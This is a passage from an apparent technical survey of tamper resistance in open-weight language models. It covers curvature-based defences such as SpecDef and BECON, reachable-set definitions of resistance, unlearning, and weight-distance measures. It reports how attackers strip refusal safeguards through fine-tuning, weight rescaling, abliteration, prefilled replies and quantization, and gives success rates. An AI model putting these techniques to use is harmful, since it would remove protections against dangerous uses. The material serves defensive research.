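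Theorem 7 shows that, under certain assumptions, a defender can make the greatest curvature arbitrarily high only by changing the weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network with inputs of bounded size. Between the weight matrices, the network applies fixed functions to each value separately, and neither these functions nor their first and second derivatives may amplify anything by much more than a factor of one. The inputs and fixed functions therefore contribute limited factors to the curvature, whereas a weight matrix can grow without limit. The team argues that the assumptions are mild for ordinary language models, and that attention and normalisation layers behave similarly.

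Theorem 8 gives the price of undoing such a change. If a network has *n* layers and the largest singular value among them is *M*, an equivalent network exists with at most (*k* − 1)*n* additional layers and a largest singular value of

*M*<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

For *M* = 1,000,000, a network with twice as many layers brings the value down to 1,000, and one with six times as many brings it down to 10. The number of layers the attacker needs therefore grows linearly with the size of the model, but only logarithmically with the defender's multiplier. To reach 10, the attacker needs at most *n* more layers for each further tenfold increase in *M*.

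The theorem is about singular values and does not itself guarantee fast training. To argue that training is fast, the team relies on experiments and on an upper bound that ties curvature to the singular values. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with one modified layer, adding one layer was enough to restore relearning at a multiplier of 10⁵, two layers at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹. The restored attacks took between 30 and 130 steps, compared with 80 for the unmodified model.

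An attacker needed more parameters to restore training when SpecDef had altered the whole network than when it had altered one layer. The team tested this on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model whose refusals fine-tuning normally removes within 10 steps. SpecDef's extra layers enlarged the model to 876 million parameters. The attacker needed about 4 times as many parameters as the enlarged model at a multiplier of 10⁵, 6 times as many at 10⁶ and 10 times as many at 10⁷. Moderate singular values in many layers compound, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further than in the one-layer test. At the highest values reported, the defence raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

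A good gaming graphics card could handle that. The same multiples would be very expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but to impose the full cost, the defender would also have to double the model's size for every user. No one has measured the trade-off at that scale.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of convergence cannot provide security. Their proof covers defences that slow training by raising the curvature, which most earlier defences do not do. The team found that the weights of models defended with RepNoise, TAR and several other methods had singular values close to those of the undefended model. These defences seemed to work by making the loss nearly flat on the harmful data.

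That kind of delay was even easier to remove. After a mild rewriting of the weights that left the outputs unchanged, attacks that had failed after 510 steps succeeded in 26 steps against RepNoise and 23 against RMU. TAR held up somewhat better, with an average score of 51% after about 70 steps and at least one run that diverged. The rewriting also cut training of the undefended model from 100 steps to 20. Much of the delay in RepNoise and RMU therefore came from how the weights expressed the model's function. Neither the theorems nor these experiments cover a safeguard that removes the knowledge itself, so that the attacker has to supply it.

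### Slowing only the harmful task

A defence that blocks all fine-tuning defeats one of the main purposes of publishing weights. Zheng and colleagues tried to slow training on a harmful task while leaving other tasks alone, which they call immunization. They studied an attacker who keeps most of the model fixed and uses gradient descent to train only a final layer that turns the model's internal features into answers. If *X* is the matrix of harmful training inputs and *θ* the matrix that converts inputs into features, the curvatures of the attacker's loss are the singular values of

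*θ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Xθ*.

The developer chooses *θ*. In their definition, a model is immunized if the condition number for the harmful task is much higher with the features than with the raw inputs, the condition number for the legitimate task is no higher, and the model still does the legitimate task well.

Whether such a *θ* exists depends on the data. If the harmful and legitimate inputs have the same directions of highest and lowest variance, no *θ* can slow one task and speed up the other. This is worrying for subjects such as biology, where much of the harmful material resembles ordinary science.

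Zheng and colleagues used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. On house sales data, where the stand-in was predicting the price, their method raised the condition number for that task about 19-fold and cut the legitimate task's to about a twentieth of its original value. They also immunized two image-recognition networks against identifying cars. The condition number for that task rose 2.4-fold in one network, which lost about six points of accuracy on its original task, and 7.9-fold in the other, which gained a point.

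In the linear case, the delay again has little bearing on what the attacker can obtain. As long as *θ* is invertible, the best possible final layer for the harmful task performs exactly as well after immunization as before. An attacker can solve for that layer directly with ordinary statistical software, without gradient descent, and the condition number then matters only if it is large enough to cause rounding errors.

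Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to language models with a method called BECON. They proved a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps, which a defender needs and the usual guarantee lacks. The bound depends on both the condition number and the size of the gradients, because training can be fast despite a high condition number if the gradients are large. BECON therefore raises the condition number and also pushes the model towards a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, so it does not apply directly to real fine-tuning.

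The team attacked a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by training it only on harmful examples. After five passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 1.0% of replies were harmful with BECON, compared with 42.6% with TAR and 13.0% with RepNoise. After 100 passes, the figure for BECON was 52.5%, close to the 54.9% and 55.8% for the other two. Raising the learning rate to 10⁻³ brought BECON to 54.5% after only five passes, removing nearly all of the protection without additional compute.

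Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Unlike SpecDef, it still allows harmless fine-tuning. The defended model learned two text-classification tasks about as well as the original or better, though it did slightly worse on school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%) and lost some general ability.

### Measuring the delay over a whole training run

The number of steps a model takes to reach a threshold such as 60% depends on which threshold the tester chooses. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that avoids a threshold. They retrain an unlearned model on the forgotten data, record its error after every step, and subtract the lowest error that training can reach. The relearning convergence delay is the sum of these differences, so it is larger when the model's error stays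 high for longer.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, they show that the delay is at most

*κ* × (starting loss − lowest loss),

where *κ* is the condition number on the forgotten data at the start of relearning. The result also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the condition number falls along the way. It suggests two ways to make relearning harder, by raising the starting loss and by raising *κ*. But since it is an upper limit, a developer can raise it without increasing the delay.

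The measure also depends on the training algorithm, which is part of its definition. In the two-weight example, starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the delay is about 0.25 under gradient descent and 0.00005 under Newton's method, a 5,000-fold difference with the same model and data.

Tran and Woo met a milder version of this problem. Their unlearning method, designed around their bound, combines training against the forgotten data with adding noise to the weights. It generally gave long delays on image classifiers retrained with gradient descent. They then added the same components to two existing methods for removing nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and measured relearning with Adam because gradient descent alone could not train that model. The delay fell from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for the other, so the additions made relearning slightly faster. Tran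 and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam's behaviour. Delays measured with one optimizer may not even rank defences correctly for another.

### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues separate two purposes that a slow-converging model might serve. In what they call the safety regime, there is no adversary, and the aim is to keep people from removing safeguards by accident. In the security regime, the aim is to stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards and may have skill and money to spend on it.

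Slow convergence suits the first purpose reasonably well. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents will probably use a standard optimizer and learning rate, and has no reason to rewrite the weights first. The protection is most useful if it applies only to harmful behaviour, as BECON attempts, because a user whose training fails altogether may choose another model. The delay could also help when a model drifts towards unsafe behaviour during training because that behaviour happens to earn a higher reward.

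Slow convergence makes a deliberate attack take longer and cost more. If a few thousand steps cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold slowdown would raise the cost to thousands. That could deter a curious individual who knows only the standard recipe, but Rosati and colleagues accept that it would not stop a state weapons programme. Even the individual is deterred only until someone more capable does the training and uploads the resulting model for others to download.

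## Resistance defined by the set of models an attacker can reach

A safeguard can slow down many methods of attack and still leave one way to produce a harmful model with few resources. The reachable set would include that model, because it contains every model that an attacker could produce with a given amount of resources, whatever the method. A list of attacks or a rate of convergence cannot rule out such an attack, because each describes only particular ways of changing the defended weights.

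### The definition

Let *w* be the defended weights and *B* the attacker's budget, which sets separate limits on compute, data and information. A procedure is any program that takes *w* as input and outputs a model. The reachable set, *R*<sub>B</sub>(*w*), contains every model that some procedure can produce from *w* within budget *B*. The harmful set, *H*, contains every model that scores above a chosen threshold on a specified harmful task and remains usable. For hazardous biology, a tester might place a model in *H* if it scores above 60% on WMDP and keeps at least 90% of its general ability.

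The defended model is resistant at budget *B* if the two sets have no member in common:

*R*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) ∩ *H* = ∅.

Many procedures involve chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. Even a program that outputs random bits has some chance of producing a harmful model, however tiny, so a demand for no overlap at all would disqualify every defence. For randomized procedures, the requirement is instead that every procedure *a* costing at most *B* satisfies

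Pr[*a*(*w*) ∈ *H*] ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is a small probability that the tester fixes in advance. Repeated attempts come out of the same budget. If one run has a 1% chance of success, a procedure that makes 100 runs succeeds at least once about 63% of the time, although the attacker also needs a way to tell which run worked.

### How this differs from surviving an attack

A safeguard survives recipe *A* if *A*(*w*) lies outside *H*. The model is resistant at budget *B* only if every procedure within that budget produces a model outside *H*. In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, TAR's biology safeguard held for 510 steps at the lowest rate but failed sooner at every higher rate, so the model is not resistant at a budget of 510 steps.

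The order in which the two sides choose also matters. Compare these claims, where every attack costs at most *B*:

- For every attack *a*, there is a defended model *w* such that *a*(*w*) is not in *H*.
- There is a defended model *w* such that, for every attack *a*, *a*(*w*) is not in *H*.

Suppose defence X stops only attack 1 and defence Y stops only attack 2. Each attack has a defence that stops it, but neither defence stops both. Developers who retrain a safeguard after each new attack may show that each known attack is stopped by some version of the safeguard. But they publish only one set of weights, and attackers can choose their attack after the weights are published.

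Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, draw a similar distinction for fine-tuning. They measure resistance as the number of updates an attack needs to bring its loss below a target. A guarantee about a single attack is "attack-relative". A robust guarantee covers a family of attacks, so the guaranteed number of updates can be no higher than the number the fastest attack in the family needs. If the attacker alters the weights before training, they count only the updates that follow, but they note that a guarantee about compute would also have to include the compute used to alter the weights.

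The reachable set never shrinks when an attacker gets a larger budget or more kinds of procedure, because the attacker can still do everything they could before. A successful attack therefore disproves resistance at the budget it used and at every larger one, and no later experiment can reverse that. A proof of resistance at one budget also covers all smaller budgets.

Since the budget has three parts, there may be no single attack that uses the least of all three. One attack might use a lot of compute and little information, and another the reverse. A model's resistance is then the boundary between budgets that allow a successful attack and budgets that do not, and a single number can describe it only if the tester fixes two of the three limits.

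### The program that prints a harmful model

The definition fails if attackers can use any procedure without it counting against their budget. For example, a program could ignore *w* and print the weights of a harmful model with seven billion parameters. It would need no training data and hardly any compute. A similar program exists for every possible model, so every model would be reachable and no defence could count as resistant.

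But such a program has to contain the weights it prints. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. If the program's length counts as information, any limit below that figure excludes the program.

An attacker could save space by storing only the changes to the defended weights. To alter one million of the seven billion weights, a program needs 16 bits for each new value and about 33 bits to specify where it goes. That makes 49 million bits, less than a two-thousandth of the full model. (The shortest such program is the basis of another measure of resistance, description length.)

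Programs that calculate the changes from the defended weights can be much shorter still. Kuo and colleagues needed 256 prompts for abliteration, the training-free attack they used against SEAM and TAR. If each prompt was about 100 characters long, the set came to roughly 200,000 bits, and the code that used it was also short.

At this scale, a few well-chosen bits can make a large difference. Kuo and colleagues had 96 variants of the attack, and measured how well a variant worked when they picked it at random and when they picked it for doing best on a separate set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM. When they used more than one variant, a prompt counted as successful if any of them worked.

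| Prompt set | One random variant | One chosen variant | Five chosen variants | All 96 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| AdvBench | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| HarmBench | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of how models respond to further training, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing one of *N* candidates adds at most log₂ *N* bits of information. Choosing among 96 variants, which adds at most about 6.6 bits, raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 4% to 58%. A single choice achieved little on HarmBench and added between 1 and 17 points against TAR. Someone has to try all the variants to find the best one, but can then share the answer in seven bits.

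The tester also has to decide which of the attacker's software to leave out of the count. Counting the operating system and the usual training libraries would add the same large amount to every attack, so it is simpler to fix a standard set of tools and count only what goes beyond it. The standard set must not include a harmful model, because a very short program could then print that model.

A limit on the attacker's information also fails to exclude programs that contain a secret. Suppose a developer found a way to lock a capability behind a random 128-bit key. A short program containing the right key exists, even if nobody could ever find it, and an information limit that allows ordinary attack code has room for 128 more bits. Cryptographers deal with this by fixing the attacker's program before drawing the key. If the definition of resistance did the same, the probability would cover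 the developer's random choices as well as the attacker's, and a program with a key written into it would almost always contain the wrong one.

### Functions instead of weights

It is better to define the members of both sets as input-output functions, which assign probabilities to the next token for any text. Weight vectors for the defended model's own architecture would be easier to handle mathematically, but harm depends on a model's outputs, and many different weight vectors give the same outputs. An attacker can also change the architecture, as in the theorem that adding layers can undo SpecDef's changes.

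The starting point is still a particular set of weights, and as SpecDef showed, two versions of the same function can respond very differently to training. This difference cannot amount to much resistance if the attacker can cheaply convert one version into the other. Suppose that rewriting *w* as *w*′ costs *c*. An attacker who starts from *w* can do the rewriting and then run any procedure that works from *w*′, so

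*R*<sub>B</sub>(*w*′) ⊆ *R*<sub>B+c</sub>(*w*).

If *c* is close to zero, *w* can be at most slightly more resistant than *w*′, however many steps of ordinary training it survives.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested such a rewriting on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one trained on strictly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The rewriting rescales two groups of attention weights in opposite directions, so the effects cancel. It takes one pass over those weights and uses no data. The team then trained each version three times on WMDP biology questions, for 293 updates each time. The table gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%, and the average accuracy at the end.

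| Model | Version | Updates to 60% | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rescaled to slow training | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | As released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rescaled to speed up training | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the weights as released, the unfiltered model learned faster. Rescaling the filtered model removed that gap on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model reversed it. Rescaling had a similar effect on a very small language model after unlearning, cutting recovery from 280 steps to 25 in a single comparison.

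The results of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although the gap is uncertain with only three runs each. A comparison of reachable sets would also need the fastest version of both models, but only the filtered model was sped up. The experiment also used only 293 updates on exam questions, compared with the 10,000 steps on biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used. It does show that ranking two models by step count can give either order, depending on which version of the weights is tested.

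### The closest published definition

Mao and colleagues define a quantity that they call reachability. Given starting weights *w*, a measure of performance *J*, a budget *B* and a stated family of procedures 𝒜, it is

Reach<sub>B</sub>(*w*) = sup<sub>*a* ∈ 𝒜</sub> E[*J*(*a*(*w*))],

where every procedure stays within *B*. The symbol E stands for the average over chance, and "sup" for the highest value that the procedures in the family can attain or approach. In words, Reach<sub>B</sub> is the best expected performance within the budget. The family specifies what inputs and feedback a procedure may use, how it may change the weights, and how it may choose between runs and decide when to stop.

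The team applied the idea to OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. The checkpoints after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens each solved 3.5% of a set of 200 arithmetic problems. Each then received 500 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In the best of four runs, the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% and the later one 55%. Even the later checkpoint's worst run, at 16.5%, beat the earlier one's best. The averages were about 5% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% for the later one.

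This work is about capability, and neither checkpoint had an added safeguard. For safeguards, it implies that two models can have identical scores on release but very different scores after training with the same budget. The checkpoint that reached only 8.5% on arithmetic went from 3% to 97.5% after the same kind of training on questions about invented people and cities. A model can therefore be resistant at some budget for one harmful task and not for another.

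The study also shows why compute alone cannot describe an attacker's budget. A checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's main pretraining stage started at 2.5% on the arithmetic problems. When correct answers were rewarded, it scored between 61.5% and 90.5% after 500 steps. In eight other runs of the same length, coin flips decided the rewards, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. None of those runs ended above 13%.

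The probability of landing in *H* is a better measure of a safeguard than expected performance. An attack that gives a score of 90% one time in ten and ruins the model otherwise has an expected score of only 9%, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Reach<sub>B</sub> reflects this only if the family of procedures includes repeating an attack and keeping the best model.

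Mao and colleagues also define the probability of reaching a target score at any time within the budget. This is closer to what an attacker wants, because an attacker could save the model at its best point even if it later got worse. In 96 coin-flip runs on checkpoints from a later stage of training, 35 passed 50% at one of the scheduled checks, but only 15 were above 50% at the end.

### Tampering without training

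A definition over all procedures is useful in practice because several methods other than fine-tuning also work. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested two kinds of tampering that involve no training. One combined malicious instructions with the start of a reply written by the attacker, and the other removed the model's internal signal for refusal. The three models tested were a small model trained from the start on data curated for safety, a Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard of the same kind as SEAM, and Qwen3.5-9B. Safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle, and the rate of harmful replies rose substantially.

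A model that always runs with the same added instructions or ready-made opening is a different input-output function from the model without them, so it belongs in the reachable set even though its weights are unchanged. Attackers can also combine methods. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues found that a ready-made opening alone raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%, abliteration alone raised it to 41%, and the two together raised it to 80%. Testing each method separately would miss this, but the definition covers any combination that fits the budget.

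Unlearning has similar weaknesses. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied variants of Li and colleagues' unlearning method. On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, the more effective variants cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 54.4% to between 25.6% and 28.2%, close to guessing. Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, then restored much of the lost accuracy, often to near its original level. Fine-tuning and an edit that removes one direction from the weights did the same. Pruning cannot add knowledge of biology, so the unlearned models must still have held most of what they seemed to have lost.

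Storing the weights at lower precision, known as quantization, can have the same effect. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), one unlearned model retained 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books, but quantization brought this back up to about 89%. According to the paper, unlearning changes the weights only slightly because it must preserve the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding often maps the old and new values to the same number, much as 0.29 and 0.31 both round to 0.3. People routinely quantize models to save memory, so this attack adds almost no information and can happen by accident.

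Developers have since made progress against this procedure. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces a method with which rounding to four bits raised a measure of remembered news by 9.4 points, to 28.8, and lowered the corresponding measure for books by 5.4. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery after quantization, using a method that alters only about 0.1% of the parameters. These methods close one easy route into the harmful set, but the results don't show whether pruning or a few fine-tuning steps would still lead there.

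The defended weights can show an attacker where the safeguard acted. Some developers of image generators erase a concept by deleting the weights most responsible for it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) describes an attack on such models that raised average accuracy on the erased concepts from 8% to 54% in seven minutes, without data or retraining. A proposed defence fills the deleted positions with random values to hide them, but large values weaken the unlearning and small ones may leave the positions identifiable. Under the definition, reading information from the published weights does not count toward the effort an attack requires.

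The family also includes gradient-free search over the weights, replacing layers with those of another model, and merging the weights of two models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes a similar view for policy. It recommends that developers assess the full range of variants that others could make from the released weights, instead of the model as published.

### The ceiling set by other sources

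An attacker can always ignore the defended weights. Let *C*(*w*) be the lowest price at which any procedure produces a member of *H* from *w*, and *C*(∅) the lowest price without *w*. Then

*C*(*w*) ≤ *C*(∅)

for every possible defence. The alternatives might be to train a model from scratch or to download an equally capable one that has no safeguard. For a task that many uncensored models can already do, *C*(∅) is close to zero, and even a perfect safeguard on one more model would not make the task harder for anyone. If the defended model is far more capable than the alternatives, the ceiling may be the cost of pretraining a comparable model.

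Information and price measure different things. Another model's weights amount to 112 billion bits but are free to download, so the two measures can differ greatly. An information limit restricts outside help, which isolates the defence by showing what an attacker can make mostly from these weights. The price shows how much the defence matters in practice. The difference *C*(∅) − *C*(*w*) is what the release saves an attacker, and a safeguard can at most reduce it to zero.

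In their study of slow convergence, Rosati and colleagues excluded attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the defended one, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. Excluding training from scratch is reasonable, since no safeguard can make it harder. But distillation uses the defended model, so the models it produces belong in the reachable set. A safeguard that depends on how the weights are arranged, as SpecDef does, has no obvious way to carry over to a new model trained on those outputs.

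The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same comparison under the name marginal risk. It reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and allows lighter checks for those well below them. But each capable model released without a durable safeguard lowers *C*(∅) for everyone who releases a similar model afterwards. The Framework warns that small increases in risk can add up across releases even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

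It also describes four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users can download models that others have already unlocked, so the relevant budget *B* is that of the most capable group likely to share its work, not that of the ordinary user.

### What changes if nobody can test every procedure

Experiments can never confirm that a model is resistant, because no tester can run every program within a budget. Cryptographers have the same problem. They cannot try every attack on a cipher, so they publish the resources the best known attack requires and, where possible, prove that certain kinds of attack must fail. For open-weight models, successful attacks give an inner bound on the reachable set, but an outer bound requires a proof.

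This definition changes which result a paper should emphasize. For TAR's biology safeguard, the main result would no longer be that it survived 510 steps at one learning rate, but that the least demanding known fine-tuning attack needs about 66 steps and 400 exam questions. The surviving run still belongs in the paper as a record of what the testers tried, but it doesn't establish a minimum for the resources an attacker needs.

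A measure of what an attack requires should cover all three parts of the budget, including the work of finding good settings. Kuo and colleagues come close by reporting success rates for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 96 variants of their attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues add that papers should state which version of the weights the testers attacked, which parts they trained, which optimizer they used and how much tuning they did.

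A single run is also too little evidence. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, three of the four runs on one OLMo-2 checkpoint ended at 57% or higher, and the fourth ended at 1.5%. A tester who ran only the fourth would have concluded that training did nothing. Reporting the number of runs and how many passed the threshold lets readers estimate what an attacker who makes more runs could expect.

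Developers can still claim resistance to a named family of procedures, such as gradient descent at any learning rate for up to 10,000 steps. This claim is narrower than the full definition but much broader than a list of tested attacks, because it covers settings that nobody has run. Readers can also see which attacks fall outside it. Without a proof, the claim is a conjecture that one successful attack can refute. A report of the fewest resources any known attack requires should also include a date, since later attacks can only lower the figure.

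## Distance between weights as the measure

Nobody can run every procedure within a budget, so developers would benefit from a measure they can compute from the weights without running attacks. The simplest candidate is weight distance, usually the L2 norm of the difference between two models' parameters, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The idea is that if unlearning barely changes the weights, the original model is easy to recover.

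### The case for distance

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made the case with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025). Researchers can name the exact images a small classifier should forget, whereas it is hard to say which training texts taught a language model a skill. A small classifier also takes little enough compute to train that researchers can retrain it without those images and use the result as a reference for complete forgetting.

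The team trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of airplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network usually labels a typical airplane correctly even if it wasn't trained on that picture. After applying one of a dozen unlearning methods, they attacked the network by training it for ten more passes at a low learning rate. In the most restricted version of the attack, this training used only the retained images.

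Several methods cut accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, about the same as for the retrained network. Training on only the retained images then brought it back to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. This training cannot by itself explain the recovery, or the retrained network would have improved too. The information must still have been in the weights. A common privacy test, used to distinguish forgotten images from ones the network never saw, did not detect this. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods, and 52.2% for the retrained network, compared with 50% for guessing.

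The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short way from the original network, and the more resistant ones had generally moved them further. The team also looked at linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between two sets of weights, *w*₀ and *w*₁:

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*w*₀ + *t* *w*₁, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

Two networks are linearly connected if every blend of their weights along the straight line between them also works well. If performance collapses partway, there is a barrier between them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, and between the original and the networks from the more resistant methods, but none between the original and the network from SCRUB.

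They then designed three unlearning methods to create distance or a barrier between the original and unlearned weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained images. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training. CBFT raises the loss at the midpoint of the line between the two sets of weights. The first two methods were much more resistant to tampering than earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier but little distance, and it was less resistant than the other two, so they judged L2 distance the more reliable predictor of resistance.

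Weight Distortion worked quickly. After one pass of unlearning followed by the attack, accuracy on the forgotten images was 61%. With an ordinary method, fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights, accuracy after the attack was 99.99% with one pass of unlearning and 66% with 100. But Weight Distortion was less accurate on new images, at about 90% compared with 93% to 94% for the ordinary method.

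The most resistant methods also had the lowest general accuracy, so distance may be partly a by-product of damage to the network. Noise could destroy the fine detail that memorised pictures depend on while also increasing the distance. The results also depended on the settings. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the team reused its settings on a network twice the size. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, it still scored 84% before any attack on the pictures it was meant to forget, against 68% for the retrained network, so it had hardly forgotten them.

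### Evidence from language models

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models. Their main experiments used the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented people. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of a forgotten answer to complete the rest word for word. The attacker trained the model for one pass on both the forgotten and the retained text.

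The table shows results for the smaller model when the goal was to forget 10% of the data. GradDiff and NPO train against the forgotten text, and RMU is Li and colleagues' unlearning method. Selective pruning and the team's own method, FRP, set chosen weights to zero. The reference model was trained without the forgotten text.

| Model | Distance from original | Extraction strength before attack | After attack | General usefulness before attack |
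|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.593 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.512 | 0.442 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.396 | 0.402 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.056 | 0.701 | 0.577 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.275 | 0.499 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 0.062 | 0.121 | 0.408 |

Distance correctly separates the two pruning methods from the three that recovered most. But the reference model recovered least, even though it lies only 3.3 from the original, about a thirtieth as far as the pruned models.

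Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. Every weight in a layer multiplies one input value. Let *x*<sub>f</sub> and *x*<sub>r</sub> be the typical size of that input on forgotten and on retained text. They give each weight *W* two importance scores:

*F* = |*W*| · *x*<sub>f</sub>/*x*<sub>r</sub> and *R* = |*W*| · *x*<sub>r</sub>/*x*<sub>f</sub>.

If *D* is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, is

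FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*),

where the cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. FRAG is high when the changes fall on weights that matter for the forgotten text but not for the rest. The reasoning is that the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. Training on retained text hardly moves a weight whose input is close to zero on that text, so a change made there survives. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has the forgotten text.

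The next table gives the rank correlation between each measure and recovery under that stronger attack. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1.

| Models | L2 distance | L2, without FRP | FRAG | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both together | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

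FRAG did much better, even without FRP, the method built on the same principle. But the pooled figures come from 30 models, or 24 without FRP, all variations on only five methods. Even if all 30 were independent, a rough 95% range for the L2 correlation would run from −0.64 to 0. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change many, and ranks the latter only roughly. FRAG also depends on how they define importance. With four other definitions, tried on the 15 smaller models, the correlation ranged from −0.84 to +0.57.

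FRP's resistance also comes with a loss of general knowledge. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, FRP cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained data did not restore it. But the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than a point. More training also weakened the resistance. On TOFU, after ten passes instead of one, extraction strength reached 0.75 for FRP, compared with 0.37 for the reference model, which was learning the answers for the first time.

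Linear connectivity did worse than distance. Chen and colleagues found no barriers among 42 models made with FRP and the three methods that train against forgotten text or its activations, so connectivity could not rank them. Pretraining may explain this, since *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining leaves almost no barriers between fine-tuned image networks. Models can also be resistant without a barrier. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), models found along smooth, low-loss curves through weight space resisted relearning of cybersecurity knowledge better than others.

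Other work suggests that the total size of a change is not very informative. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four language models. Methods that produced equal forgetting changed the models' internal sensitivities very differently. Some hardly changed them, and some changed them as much for neighbouring subjects as for the target. They did not test whether these differences predict relearning.

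### Why a large distance does not establish resistance

The distance in these experiments is measured from the defended weights *w* to the original weights *w*₀. What matters to an attacker is the distance to the nearest member of the harmful set *H*. If the original model is in *H*, then

min<sub>*h* ∈ *H*</sub> ‖*w* − *h*‖ ≤ ‖*w* − *w*₀‖.

The right-hand side is only an upper bound. A developer can increase it indefinitely without moving away from other harmful models, and can even end up at one. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of the Qwen model, which moved it an L2 distance of 404, about 15 times as far as RMU had. By that measure it would be one of the best-defended models in the comparison, but it still scored 56.2% on the cybersecurity questions.

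Rescaling can also change the distance between weights without changing what the model does. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (2, 3) and (2000, 0.003) both multiply the input by 6, so they define the same function, but they lie about 1,998 apart. Language models contain many such pairs, and SpecDef exploits them. Swapping two internal units along with all their connections also changes the weight vector but not the function. A developer could use either trick to produce a very large distance in seconds without removing any capability.

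*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) deliberately moves weights in this way to hide what a network has unlearned. Otherwise, someone with copies of the network from before and after unlearning can compare them and work out what it forgot. The method's prediction-preserving changes cut such attackers' advantage by up to 92%. The extra distance helps because these attackers rely on the difference between the two models, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants a capable model.

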